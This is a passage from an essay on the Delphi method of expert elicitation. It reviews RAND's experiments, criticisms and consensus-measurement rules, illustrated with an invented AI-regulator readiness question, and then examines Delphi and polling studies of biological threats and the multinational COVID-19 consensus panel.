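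Dalkey used the almanac experiments to estimate how strongly the group's answer and the truth each influenced students' revisions. Students whose first answers were far from the median tended to make large changes. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth also tended to change their answers more. This second effect was much weaker, but without it feedback would do little except bring the answers closer together. Dalkey could not fully explain it. Seeing the group's answer apparently led some students to use knowledge they hadn't drawn on the first time.

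As a result, the spread of the final answers makes the group seem to know more than it does. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread. In the second round, the spread was much smaller but the errors had hardly fallen, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. A policymaker who wants to judge how uncertain a panel is should therefore look at the spread in the first round, before the experts have seen one another's answers.

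Earlier RAND work and the 1968 experiments both found that self-rated competence was a poor guide to which individuals were accurate. But a group's average self-rating was a useful guide to which questions it would answer well. On questions where the group felt confident, the median was typically off by only about 15 percent if the first-round answers were close together, but by a factor of about 2.6 if they were widely scattered. Facilitators could publish both the average self-rating and the spread of answers with almost no extra work.

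To reduce the pull of the median, Dalkey proposed telling each panelist only where her answer ranked in the group, for instance that it was higher than 80 percent of the others. She would then know that her answer was unusual but would have no number to copy. He had not yet tried this. He had tried asking for ranges, because he suspected that people have a rough spread of values in mind when they give a single number, and that combining these spreads might produce a more accurate group estimate. In two experiments, students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question. In one, with thirty students, feedback improved the median on ten questions and worsened it on only one, the best result of the series. The students' combined ranges had a spread about three times as wide as that of single estimates. People evidently know that they are unsure but cannot show it when asked for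 a single number.

### Testing whether reasons help

Most facilitators feed back reasons as well as numbers, and Dalkey tested this practice separately. After the second round, students whose answers lay outside the first round's interquartile range wrote down their reasons. The researchers gave the whole group a summary of these reasons before the third round. A control group answered the same number of rounds but received only medians and quartiles. Between the first and last rounds, the group that saw reasons improved on 8 questions and got worse on 11, while the control group improved on 6 and got worse on 4. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that reasons help.

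The earlier experiment with graduate students had a similar result. Its questionnaire sessions had four rounds and included reasons. The answers were most accurate in the second round and became less accurate afterwards.

The 1968 result is good evidence that exchanging reasons does not help when panelists have no facts to share. The students had very little to tell one another. Someone who guesses at the number of telephones in Africa can offer only another guess as a reason, and Dalkey was not surprised that "piling opinion on opinion" soon stopped being useful. The result would be a serious problem for the Delphi method if it also held for panels whose members know more, since the exchange of reasons is the main thing that distinguishes the method from repeated polling. But Dalkey ran no experiment in which anybody fed back hard information, so his result does not show how much panels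 gain when some members know more than others, which is the situation the method was meant for. A panel on AI safeguards, for example, might include an engineer who has run the test in question and knows that it takes six weeks, and her reason would give the others a fact they lacked.

Gordon and Helmer thought they had made too little use of respondents' reasons. Some respondents had objected that the median and quartiles were unfair to a lone forecaster with an extreme view, who might be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that the method rejects such a view only if its holder fails to justify it to the others. But they conceded that in practice they had not insisted enough on hearing the minority's reasons or given anyone a proper chance to criticise those reasons. They had also dropped some proposals early and never returned to them.

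### Sackman's attack and the later reviews

By 1974 the method was widely used, and Sackman wanted people to stop using it until experiments had established its principles and main applications. He conceded that it might be useful for stimulating ideas informally. For anything more, he recommended rigorous questionnaires designed with the help of social scientists trained in psychological measurement.

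Besides the charge of false consensus, Sackman argued that Delphi questions were vague, that panelists answered them with snap judgements, and that experts' answers differed little from laymen's. The charge of vagueness was plainly fair, since Gordon and Helmer had themselves said that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous and that they had sometimes asked for the exact date of something that was bound to happen gradually.

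The evidence for the charge about snap judgements is less clear. When Dalkey varied the time that students had to answer, they did best with about thirty seconds and slightly worse with one or two minutes. Extra time apparently makes people more likely to confuse themselves when they are guessing an almanac figure. Dalkey warned against applying this result to harder questions, and a panelist who must judge whether a law is enforceable surely needs time to read it.

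The third charge, that experts answer no better than informed laymen, matters most for panels on new risks. If it is true, a facilitator who spends months recruiting distinguished specialists gives the panel more authority but doesn't make it more accurate. The student experiments can't refute the charge, because they included no experts. The 1964 forecasts also give little reason to doubt it, since specialists in automation and space knew far more than the public about the technology of their day and were still decades off about what would follow.

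Defenders of the method usually answer that the alternatives are worse. Gordon and Helmer had made this argument ten years earlier, when they wrote that the same objections apply with even greater force to less systematic ways of using intuition. This is a good reason to prefer Delphi to a meeting, but a weak answer to Sackman, who was proposing a better questionnaire. A well-designed survey of independent experts costs less than a Delphi study and avoids any pressure to conform, so the extra rounds are justified only if they make the answer more accurate or bring out useful reasons. On the almanac questions, they made the answers slightly more accurate.

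Later reviewers disagreed about how to read the experiments. Fred Woudenberg reviewed the quantitative studies in 1991 and found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements. He attributed most of the consensus to group pressure. Gene Rowe and George Wright were more favourable in 1999. They found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups and the plain average of independent answers in most studies that made the comparison. But they found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and they warned that laboratory versions of the method, which often use students and give only statistical feedback, differ a good deal from the original idea.

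The two reviews are more compatible than they first appear. Feedback can push people to conform and still improve the average, as long as those who change their answers are usually the ones who were further from the truth. That depends on the panel. A student who knows nothing about telephones is probably aware of it and will change her answer. On a panel of eminent people, the most junior or most polite member may be the one who changes, even if their answer was closer to the truth.

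### Weighting experts by their record

A facilitator can also test her experts instead of relying on them to correct one another. In performance weighting, she includes questions whose answers she knows, or will soon know, and gives more weight to the experts who answer them well. Suppose the five experts who answered 40, 60, 90, 100 and 110 receive weights of 5, 5, 20, 35 and 35 percent based on the test questions. Their weighted average is 96.5, compared with a plain average of 80. This difference doesn't come from conformity, because no expert has changed an answer.

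The test questions usually ask for ranges. If an expert is 90 percent sure that each of her ranges contains the true value, about nine in ten should contain it. If only half do, she is overconfident and deserves less weight, however distinguished she is. When two experts' ranges are equally reliable, the narrower ranges are more informative.

The almanac data contain some support for this approach. The best students were off by an average factor of about 1.6 and the worst by about 8. Credentials were a poor guide to accuracy. Dalkey had expected science students to beat humanities students, but the humanities students did better. He also reassigned the answers at random to create imaginary students, and their scores were spread almost as widely as the real ones, so much of the apparent difference in skill was luck. The correlation between a student's accuracy on the odd-numbered and even-numbered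 questions ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6, so twenty questions gave a useful but rather noisy measure of skill.

If the test is noisy, a facilitator may give most of the weight to whoever was lucky. She can reduce this risk by asking more questions or by limiting how much weight anyone can gain or lose. A harder problem is finding test questions that resemble the one she cares about. An expert may accurately predict next year's computing costs, but that skill may not carry over to estimating the chance that a regulator could contain an AI accident. This matters a great deal when the choice of weights decides the result, as it would in a panel that combined AI risk specialists with trained forecasters, because the two groups differ widely on the chance of catastrophe.

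### Simulated panelists

Some researchers now give the questionnaires to language models instructed to answer as different kinds of expert. A simulated panel costs almost nothing, finishes in minutes and has no dropouts between rounds. A researcher can also run the same panel a hundred times with different feedback, which nobody could do with people.

The obvious weakness of using twenty simulated experts is that they may be a single source of information. A model told to answer as a bank's security chief and then as a police investigator draws on the same training for both. If the errors of twenty panelists have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their answers leaves about 95 percent of the typical error of a single one. Further rounds would hardly help, because the panelists would be exchanging reasons that the same model could have produced for any of them. Using models from several developers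 should lower the correlation, but those models have learned from much of the same text.

Agreement between a simulated panel and a human one also shows only that the model can reproduce what such experts tend to say. If the experts are wrong, a faithful imitation is wrong too, and comparing the two panels will not reveal the error. Testing accuracy requires comparing each panel's judgments with what later happened.

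The almanac method would not work for this test, because a language model has probably been trained on the almanac. The researcher would need questions that nobody could answer when the model was trained, such as how many serious cyberattacks a government agency would record the following year. She could then compare four forecasts with the outcome: one answer from one model, the simulated panel's median, and the human panel's median before and after feedback. If the simulated panel did no better than the single answer, its apparent discussion would not have improved accuracy. Comparing the human panel's two medians would show whether its extra rounds had made it more accurate.

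## How agreement is measured: one readiness question worked through

Very few questions about readiness have an outcome to check the panel's median against, so facilitators usually report how far the panelists agreed. Whether the panel counts as agreeing can depend heavily on the rule they use. In an invented example, twenty experts rate the statement "The regulator could halt deployment of a dangerous AI model within 72 hours" from 1 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly). The facilitator sends back the ratings and reasons, including a former official's remark that the regulator has nobody on duty at weekends, and the experts rate the statement again.

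| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in round 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Experts in round 2 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1 the median is 3 and the middle half of the answers runs from 2 to 4, so the interquartile range is 2. In round 2 the median is 2 and the middle half runs from 2 to 3, so the interquartile range is 1. The panel has clearly moved towards "probably not", but it may not have reached a consensus.

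### The same votes under different rules

One common rule for a five-point scale is that the interquartile range must be no more than 1, and Round 2 meets it. Another rule is that at least 75 percent of the panel must be on the same side of the scale. Round 2 fails this one, because only 14 of the 20 experts (70 percent) answered 1 or 2. A third rule could require at least 90 percent of the answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to lie exactly on it. Round 2 meets the first condition, because 18 experts (exactly 90 percent) answered 1, 2 or 3. It misses the second by one person, because 12 experts (exactly 60 percent) answered 2, the median.

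Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81 percent defined consensus as a percentage of agreement. The most common cut-offs were 70 percent (87 studies), 80 percent (67) and 75 percent (49), and the full range was 40 to 100 percent. The invented panel would have reached consensus at the 70 percent cut-off but not at 75 or 80 percent.

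In a panel of twenty, each expert accounts for five percentage points. If one of the four experts who answered 3 changes to 2 in the next round, 75 percent of the answers are on the low side and 65 percent are at the median, so the panel meets all three rules. That expert may have thought of something new, or may just want the study to end. Schifano and Niederberger note that tired or unmotivated panelists may take shortcuts, such as agreeing with the majority to end the study. They also describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group if they had heard that agreement was above 75 percent. A facilitator who tells panelists how close they are to the threshold may therefore make them more likely to reach it.

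The interquartile range has a different weakness. It leaves out up to a quarter of the panel at each end. If sixteen experts answered 2 and four answered 5, the interquartile range would be 0, the best possible score, even though one expert in five was certain that the regulator could act in time. *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home*, a protocol for a Delphi study, deals with this problem by requiring at least 70 percent of the experts to rate a factor as critical and allowing no more than 15 percent to rate it as unimportant. Adapted to the regulator question, this rule would reject the panel with four confident dissenters but accept the panel in round 2, where only two experts (10 percent) answered 4 or 5.

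Some rules count agreement only when the panel gives high ratings. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture* describes a planned Norwegian study of nursing care staff that will include an item in its definition if at least 80 percent of the panel rate it 4 or 5 and the median is at least 4. That rule makes sense for choosing the parts of a definition, but it would be a mistake in a study of readiness, because a panel that unanimously answered "certainly not" would fail it just as a divided panel would. A government would want to distinguish between these results, since unanimous agreement that the regulator could not act would be among the most useful answers the panel could give.

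The length of the scale also matters. Schifano and Niederberger cite a comparison by Lange and colleagues of scales with three, five and nine points, all with a cut-off of 75 percent. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the researchers counted different numbers of points as agreement on each scale. A reader can't compare two studies that both report "75 percent agreement" without knowing which answers they counted. Schifano and Niederberger could not determine this for 35 of the 287 studies.

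The middle of the scale causes a similar problem. The four experts who answered 3 may think the regulator has an even chance of acting in time, or they may not know. Suppose the questionnaire had offered "cannot judge" and all four had chosen it. Then 14 of the remaining 16 experts, or 88 percent, would have been on the low side, and the panel would have met even an 80 percent rule. Anyone reporting that figure should also say that a fifth of the panel felt unable to answer.

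### Averages and split panels

The mean in round 1 was 3. It would also have been 3 if all twenty experts had answered 3, or if ten had answered 1 and ten had answered 5. Everyone on the first panel would be unsure, while the second would be split into two strongly opposed camps. The median would also be 3 for both panels, but the interquartile range would distinguish them, at 0 for the first and 4 for the second.

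Irene Anne Jillson ran into this problem in a Policy Delphi on American drug policy, which she describes in Linstone and Turoff's 1975 book. Her panel rated 55 policy objectives for feasibility and desirability on five-point scales, with 1 as the most favourable rating. She averaged the ratings and sorted the averages into bands, so that an average feasibility rating between 2.6 and 3.4, for example, meant "may or may not be feasible". She noted that averaging treats the points on the scale as equally spaced, which nobody had established.

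Jillson also published the votes on objectives that had divided the panel. On one, 32 percent of respondents chose 1, the most favourable rating, 18 percent chose 2, 9 percent chose 3, 23 percent chose 4 and 18 percent chose 5, the least favourable. The average is about 2.8, which falls in the middle band, though few respondents chose the middle rating. Jillson called the feasibility of 21 objectives indeterminable because the votes on them were polarised or widely spread. A reader who saw only the averages would have mistaken some of these for lukewarm agreement.

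A percentage can also hide a split between groups. Suppose the invented panel had fourteen academics and six former officials, and the academics all thought the regulator would be too slow while the officials all thought it would manage. The facilitator would report 70 percent agreement, but that would only be the academics' share of the panel. With seven of each, the same opinions would have produced 50 percent. Reporting each group's results separately would show the split, but small panels rarely have enough members for this. Schifano and Niederberger cite advice to analyse groups separately when each has 15 to 20 members. The Norwegian researchers expect a panel of 20 in total and have ruled out such comparisons.

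### Kendall's W

Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, measures how similarly several people rank several things. It can't be calculated for the 72-hour question alone, but a facilitator could use it if she asked the experts to rank the regulator's weaknesses by urgency.

Suppose three experts rank four weaknesses: unclear duties, missing powers, untested measures and too few staff. The first expert ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, the second 1, 3, 2, 4, and the third 2, 1, 3, 4. The facilitator adds up the ranks for each weakness, which gives 4, 6, 8 and 12. If the experts had no common order at all, the four totals would all be close to their average, 7.5. She subtracts 7.5 from each total, squares the differences and adds them to get *S*, which is 35 here. With *m* experts and *n* items, and no tied ranks,

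*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

*W* is therefore 35/45, or about 0.78. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when the items' rank totals are all equal. The totals are also equal when half the experts rank the items in one order and the other half in the exact reverse, so a very low *W* shows that the panel has no common order but doesn't show whether it has split into two camps.

But *W* measures only the order of the answers, which is a serious limitation for questions about readiness. Suppose the experts rate four of the regulator's powers, and the facilitator converts the ratings to ranks. One expert rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Their rankings are identical, so *W* is 1, but the first expert thinks the regulator is nearly ready and the second thinks it is hardly ready. *W* is therefore better suited to asking what to fix first than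 whether anything needs fixing. Few researchers use it. Schifano and Niederberger found measures of this kind in only six of their 287 studies.

### When the answers stop moving

A common measure of stability compares the number of experts who chose each rating in successive rounds. In the example, these numbers changed by 1, 7, 0, 4 and 2, for a total of 14. An expert who changes ratings lowers one number and raises another, so the facilitator halves the total. The result is a net change of seven of the twenty answers, or 35 percent.

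M. Scheibe, M. Skutsch and J. Schofer, who also contributed to the 1975 book, proposed using stability to decide when to stop. The limit usually quoted from their work is 15 percent, or three experts in a panel of twenty. Opinions in the invented panel are still changing by well over this limit, so it needs another round even though it has already met the rule on the interquartile range.

This measure counts only net movement. If one expert moved from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the totals would stay the same and the facilitator would record no change. She knows who gave which answer, so she could also count individual changes. At least seven experts must have changed their ratings between the two rounds.

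It also makes sense to stop when a panel disagrees but its answers are stable. If ten experts answer 1 and ten answer 5 in two successive rounds, and both sides have read each other's reasons, a fifth or sixth questionnaire will probably do little but tire them. The facilitator can report two settled opinions and explain what divides them. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) describes an ideal version of the method in which rounds continue until the answers show some stability. In practice, researchers seldom repeat the questionnaire more than once or twice, so many would have stopped about where the invented panel is now.

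### Two experts leave

Suppose the facilitator does hold a third round. The two experts who answered 4 and 5 are tired of being asked to justify themselves and do not reply. The other eighteen give the same answers as before.

| Rule | Round 2, 20 experts | Round 3, 18 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of at most 1 | 1, met | 0, met |
| At least 75% on one side | 70%, not met | 78%, met |
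| At least 90% within one point of the median and more than 60% on it | 90% and 60%, not met | 100% and 67%, met |

The panel now meets every rule, but only because the two experts who disagreed have left. The remaining experts have not changed their answers, so the results also look stable. If a report gave only the final percentages, readers would see a firm consensus that the regulator could not act in time, and would not know that the two experts had left.

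Experts also leave because they are busy, which doesn't necessarily inflate agreement. If two of the experts who answered 2 had left instead, the share on the low side would have fallen to 67 percent. To test how much the departures matter, the facilitator can add back the last answers of those who left. Here that returns the share to 70 percent, and she can publish both figures.

Losses on this scale are common. In the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the median panel had 31 members in the first round and 26 in the last. Retention was no better in a panel of Delphi specialists. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers who had written Delphi studies or research on the method, and 91 of them completed the first round, 69 the second and 56 the third.

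### Rules chosen too late

A facilitator who chooses the rule for consensus after seeing the answers can pick one that gives the result she wants. After round 2 of the example, she could truthfully report either a consensus or the lack of one. This need not be dishonest, because a researcher who has spent a year on a panel may find the rule that produces a result more natural.

How often this happens is hard to establish, because many papers are too vague. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* cites a 2014 review by Diamond and colleagues, which found that nearly every study had its own standard for consensus and about 26 percent did not define it. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that 89 percent of authors in one review of 100 studies had defined consensus in advance, but only 43 to 47 percent had done so in three other reviews. Schifano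 and Niederberger set aside 194 of the 490 papers they screened because they could not tell whether the study was a Delphi or how its authors had determined consensus.

Researchers have written several guidelines to improve this. CREDES, which came out of palliative care, addresses late-chosen rules most directly. Its checklist, reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, calls for researchers to define consensus in advance, unless the study is too exploratory. They should also decide beforehand how to treat each item in the next round, when to end the study, and what to do if the panel does not agree. Planning for disagreement is especially useful in judging readiness, where disagreement may itself be a warning. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, for example, set a threshold of 85 percent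 because its panel was small, sent items with 70 to 85 percent agreement to a third round, and reported the items that still fell short as areas of divergence instead of dropping them.

The two newer guidelines are broader. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) is a guideline for biomedicine that covers all consensus methods, including those that involve meetings. DELPHISTAR, which came from the survey by Niederberger and colleagues, is meant for every kind of Delphi study in the health and social sciences. It has 38 items, 20 of them on methods.

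Niederberger and colleagues clearly stated that they kept an item if at least 75 percent of respondents rated it 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. But they removed each item from the questionnaire once it passed. If an item passed in the first round, nobody reconsidered their rating after seeing the group's answers, so the result was in effect that of an ordinary poll, and its stability is unknown. A reporting guideline can make such choices visible but can't guarantee good ones, and few researchers may follow it. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, no guideline for reporting Delphi studies is widely adopted yet.

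### Writing an item that experts can answer

Even if the panel rated the invented statement unanimously, a legislator would still be unsure what to do about it. A low rating, like "badly lagging" in CFR's survey, could mean that the regulator lacks legal powers, which would require a new law, or that it lacks weekend staff, which would require a larger budget. The statement also doesn't specify which regulator it means, what makes a model dangerous, when the 72 hours begin, or whether "halt deployment" means refusing new customers or cutting off existing ones.

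Jillson's study had a similar problem. One of the objectives that divided her panel or scattered its votes was to reduce the number of people using dangerous drugs for recreation. An expert who imagined a small reduction could reasonably call this feasible, while one who imagined halving the number could call it hopeless. Jillson did define each point on her scales, which many researchers neglect to do. "Definitely feasible" meant that no research was needed, the resources were available, there were no major political obstacles and the public would accept the measure. But this combined four judgements in a single rating, so a panelist who thought a measure was cheap but politically impossible had no correct answer to give.

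A better item names the actor and the power it would use, sets a time limit with a clear starting point, and describes something an observer could check. One such item is "Within 72 hours of an incident report, the National AI Agency could make a developer block all outside access to the reported model." Schifano and Niederberger cite a recommendation to keep items to 25 words or fewer, and this one has 23. They also cite an experiment in which longer and more abstract statements drew more moderate answers. The facilitator can put definitions in a note above the item, including which incidents count and which section of the law the agency would use.

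She should first ask a lawyer whether that section allows such an order. If it doesn't, she can tell the panel so and ask instead how quickly the agency could act if parliament granted the power. If it does, the experts can concentrate on what the lawyer can't look up, such as whether anyone would read the report on a Saturday night and whether the developer could cut off all access to the model in time. She could also replace the vague ratings with probabilities, because "probably not" could mean 40 percent to one expert and 5 percent to another.

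The agency could then test the answer with an unannounced drill. It would file a mock report about a test model late one Saturday and have somebody outside the company try every hour to log in. If that person still had access on Wednesday morning, the agency would have missed the deadline, regardless of what percentage of the panel had expected it to succeed.

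## Biological threats: a panel that split, a panel that agreed, and readiness scores tested by a pandemic

No government can stage a biological attack to find out whether its advisers judged the danger correctly, so officials rely heavily on expert opinion. In 2015 Crystal Boddie, Matthew Watson, Gary Ackerman and Gigi Kwik Gronvall published a Delphi study of that opinion, *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, in *Science*. They asked specialists how likely a large biological attack was within ten years, and the answers ranged from very unlikely to practically certain. The panelists also disagreed about who was likely to attack and how useful intelligence would be.

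### How far apart the experts were

An earlier poll shows in more detail how such estimates vary. In 2004 and 2005 Richard Lugar, a US senator known for his work against the spread of nuclear weapons, put 21 questions about weapons of mass destruction to experts he and his staff had picked. Of the 132 people they approached, 85 took part, some after a call from Lugar himself. The poll had only one round, so participants did not see each other's answers. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) re-examined the results in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

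Seventy-nine of the experts estimated the chance that terrorists would carry out a major biological attack within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The median was 20 percent, but a minority of very high answers pulled the average up to about 33 percent. In their tests, Booker and colleagues also found large numbers of answers between 50 and 59 percent. Some of these were no doubt real estimates, but people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

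None of the attacks in Lugar's questions had occurred by the time Booker and colleagues wrote. The experts who answered 100 percent were therefore wrong, but the outcome is little help in judging which of the other estimates were more accurate. If the three risks were independent, the median estimates implied about a 54 percent chance (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85) of ten years without a nuclear attack or a major biological or chemical attack by terrorists. The average estimates still implied a 33 percent chance. The ten years that Boddie's panel considered have also passed without a publicly known large attack, which is similarly weak evidence about the accuracy of its estimates.

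Another question in the poll is better evidence that these experts overestimated danger. The median forecast was that six more countries would have nuclear weapons within twenty years, and one expert expected fifty. By 2025 only North Korea had been added, with its first test in 2006. A count is easier to score than a probability because it can be compared directly with the actual number.

The poll's wording also affected which forecasts could count as correct. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Lugar had asked only about chemical attacks by terrorists, and the evidence pointed to the Syrian government. An expert who had foreseen exactly this attack would therefore have received no credit. Differences in experts' probability estimates can thus conceal disagreement about likely attackers, such as Boddie's panel showed.

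### Why the reasons did not bring them together

RAND's students revised their estimates about telephones in Africa because they knew they were guessing. A specialist who has spent twenty years on bioweapons is less likely to revise hers, because she has already heard most of the arguments in the facilitator's summary and decided what she thinks of them.

The few past attacks do not settle much, since optimists and pessimists know the same cases and can each cite them. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 harmed nobody, and optimists conclude that biological weapons are hard to make work. Pessimists cite the anthrax spores posted to American journalists and senators in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a single government scientist had sent them, so pessimists argue that one skilled insider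 is enough.

Small differences in how they read these stories lead to very different probabilities. Suppose the optimist expects one serious attempt at a large attack in ten years and gives it a 1 percent chance of success, so her estimate is 1 percent. The pessimist expects ten attempts, each with a 20 percent chance, so his estimate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If the facilitator circulates a report that laboratory equipment has become cheaper, the optimist might double the chance of success and raise her estimate to 2 percent. To raise it much further, she would need evidence about how many people want to attack, and that evidence is often secret.

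The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is a useful comparison because its entrants also exchanged written arguments and then revised their forecasts. They included biorisk specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 14 of the questions concerned biological risk, including how likely a pathogen was to kill more than 1 percent of the human population. Across the whole tournament, months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts of catastrophe.

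### What a government can do with a split

If a facilitator had pressed Boddie's panel towards a single figure, officials would have had a worse guide to action. People can put too much trust in such figures. Lugar had warned that his poll was not scientific, but most of the documents that Booker and colleagues found citing it took the results at face value.

An official who sees the full range of estimates can tell which decisions depend on the dispute. Suppose a vaccine stockpile costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if an attack occurred. The stockpile is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 2 percent. A detection network that costs $20 billion and would prevent the same damage is worth buying only if the chance is above 40 percent. If five experts put the chance at 1, 5, 20, 60 and 95 percent, four of them should favour the stockpile and two should favour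 the network. The government can buy the stockpile without waiting for the experts to agree, and should spend its research money on the questions that divide them over the network.

The same researchers found more agreement when they asked about oversight. Their companion study, *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017), surveyed American biosecurity experts about research in which government laboratories study dangerous pathogens to defend against them. (Crystal Boddie published this one as Crystal Watson.) The questions covered the need for such research, its risks, the rules it should follow, when work on a pathogen can stop, and who in government should set priorities. The results supported both the research and continued review of it. But Watson and colleagues concluded that the "red line", meaning research that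 nobody should do at all, still needed discussion. A government could use these findings to justify a review board, but not yet to specify what the board must forbid.

### Ninety-eight items on COVID-19

Lazarus, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*, obtained far more agreement from a far larger panel. Four co-chairs chose a core group of 40 people from 25 countries, and the core group nominated other experts. The organisers also searched the medical literature for researchers in countries where they had not yet invited anyone. The final panel had 386 members from 112 countries and territories, about half of them in low- and middle-income countries.

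In the first round, the panelists rated draft statements about the pandemic and could suggest changes to each one. In the second, they rated the statements again, along with a first draft of the recommendations, and could again suggest changes. The core group also met online to seek consensus, which departed from anonymity for the people with the most influence over the text. In the third round, the panelists considered the final statements and recommendations, but could comment only on each group of items as a whole.

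Panelists could agree, somewhat agree, somewhat disagree, disagree, or say they were not qualified to respond. Lazarus and colleagues counted the first two answers as agreement and graded each item by its percentage: U for unanimous agreement, A for 90 to 99 percent, B for 78 to 89 percent and C for 67 to 77 percent. Of the 41 statements, 39 received an A and two received a B. Of the 57 recommendations, two received a U, 53 received an A and two received a B. The two unanimous recommendations were that community leaders, scientists and health authorities should develop messages together, and that countries should use standard definitions of cases and deaths.

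These five items drew the most dissent in the last round.

| Item, shortened | Agree | Somewhat agree | Disagree or somewhat disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider economic incentives to raise vaccination rates | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| People able to make decisions have the right to decide about vaccination, even against medical advice | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Blaming the unvaccinated shifts attention from government accountability | 57% | 31% | 12% |
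| Where tests are scarce, consider diagnosing COVID-19 from symptoms | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| The voluntarily unvaccinated use a disproportionate share of health resources | 65% | 25% | 10% |

Four of the five recommendations concern people who refuse a vaccine. Another four drew 7 or 8 percent dissent, and all would have governments or the World Health Organization (WHO) use more power. One was to consider making publishers of false health information liable, and another was to consider broad restrictions on civil liberties if a dangerous variant appeared.

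### Where the agreement came from

The panel largely agreed before receiving any feedback. Average agreement with the statements was 89 percent in the first round, 90 percent in the second and 96 percent in the third. Average agreement with the recommendations rose from 93 to 98 percent. The later rounds can therefore account for only a few percentage points, and most of the consensus must have come from the choice of panelists and the content of the items.

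Dropouts explain little of the late rise. About 85 percent of the panel answered the second survey and 82 percent the third, a loss of about a dozen people. Even if all of them had been dissenters and nobody else had changed their ratings, agreement with the statements would have risen only from 90 to about 93 percent. The rest of the rise came from new wording, changed minds, or both, and nobody can separate these effects because the text and the ratings changed together.

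Panel selection is a more serious worry. People tend to nominate colleagues whose work they respect, and rarely those whose work they think is badly wrong. In 2024 Kasper Kepp, John Ioannidis and colleagues argued in *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* that at least 35 percent of the core group had campaigned for eliminating the virus, a much stricter aim than most governments had by then. Ioannidis was a well-known critic of lockdowns and not a neutral judge, but readers can check the claim. Such a core group would probably nominate more people who favoured elimination, and searching for authors in neglected countries adds geographical variety but not necessarily dissent.

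The panelists also had a reason to want the exercise to succeed, since they stood to be credited in *Nature*, where the paper's author list contains several hundred names. The prospect of credit may also help explain why few panelists dropped out over the three questionnaires. The published table classifies 66 percent of the panel as working in civil society and only 10 percent in academia, which seems inconsistent with the many universities listed beside their names. The table also doesn't show how many had ever run a health service.

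Smaller panels face the same difficulty with nominations. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a Delphi study of biosecurity in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, aimed for 8 to 20 experts and found some of them through referrals from participants. The selection criteria were academic degrees, publications, reputation and influence. These criteria keep out cranks, but they can also exclude people who think the whole field is mistaken, because such people seldom have a high reputation in it.

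Broad wording probably contributed as much to the agreement as selection did. For example, 97 percent agreed without reservation that healthcare organisations should support their workers' physical, mental and social well-being. It would be odd to disagree, but a hospital director could not use this recommendation to decide whether to spend money on counselling, extra nurses or better masks. One of the panel's highest-ranked recommendations, a "whole-of-society approach" to pandemic planning, is also hard to oppose and hard to carry out because it gives nobody a particular duty.

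Two statements about vaccination were worded broadly enough to support opposite policies. Ninety-two percent of the panel agreed or somewhat agreed that governments may override a person's choice not to be vaccinated when the risk to others is "sufficiently severe", and 84 percent agreed that a person able to make decisions has the right to decide whether to be vaccinated. At least three-quarters of the panel must therefore have accepted both. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, because each panelist could decide what counts as "sufficiently severe". But a minister deciding whether to make vaccination compulsory for nurses could cite the panel on either side.

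The scale also made consensus easier to reach. It had no midpoint, so lukewarm panelists had to lean one way, and "somewhat agree" counted as much as "agree". If Lazarus and colleagues had required 75 percent of respondents to choose "agree", ten of the 41 statements and four of the 57 recommendations would have failed. At 80 percent, 20 statements would have failed. A stricter scale can produce less consensus. In *Prioritization of public health financing, organization, and workforce transformation*, a Canadian panel rated the importance of nine propositions, and only "very important" and "extremely important" counted toward consensus. The panel reached consensus on two propositions in the first round, four in the second and six in the third.

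Lazarus and colleagues acknowledged part of this, writing that repeated revision can raise agreement but also bring out disagreements that may need special effort later. They reported separately on the recommendations with the most dissent and published the full breakdown for every item. They also let panelists say when a question was outside their field, and 14 percent of respondents did so on one claim about animals as a source of new variants. On several items, they found that dissenters were more likely to work in poorer countries. One such item was the third-ranked recommendation, to combine vaccines with other prevention measures and financial support, although only about a dozen people opposed it. These practices are strengths, and the recalculations above depend on them. But they do not answer the objection about selection, because the published breakdown shows only how the chosen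 panelists voted.

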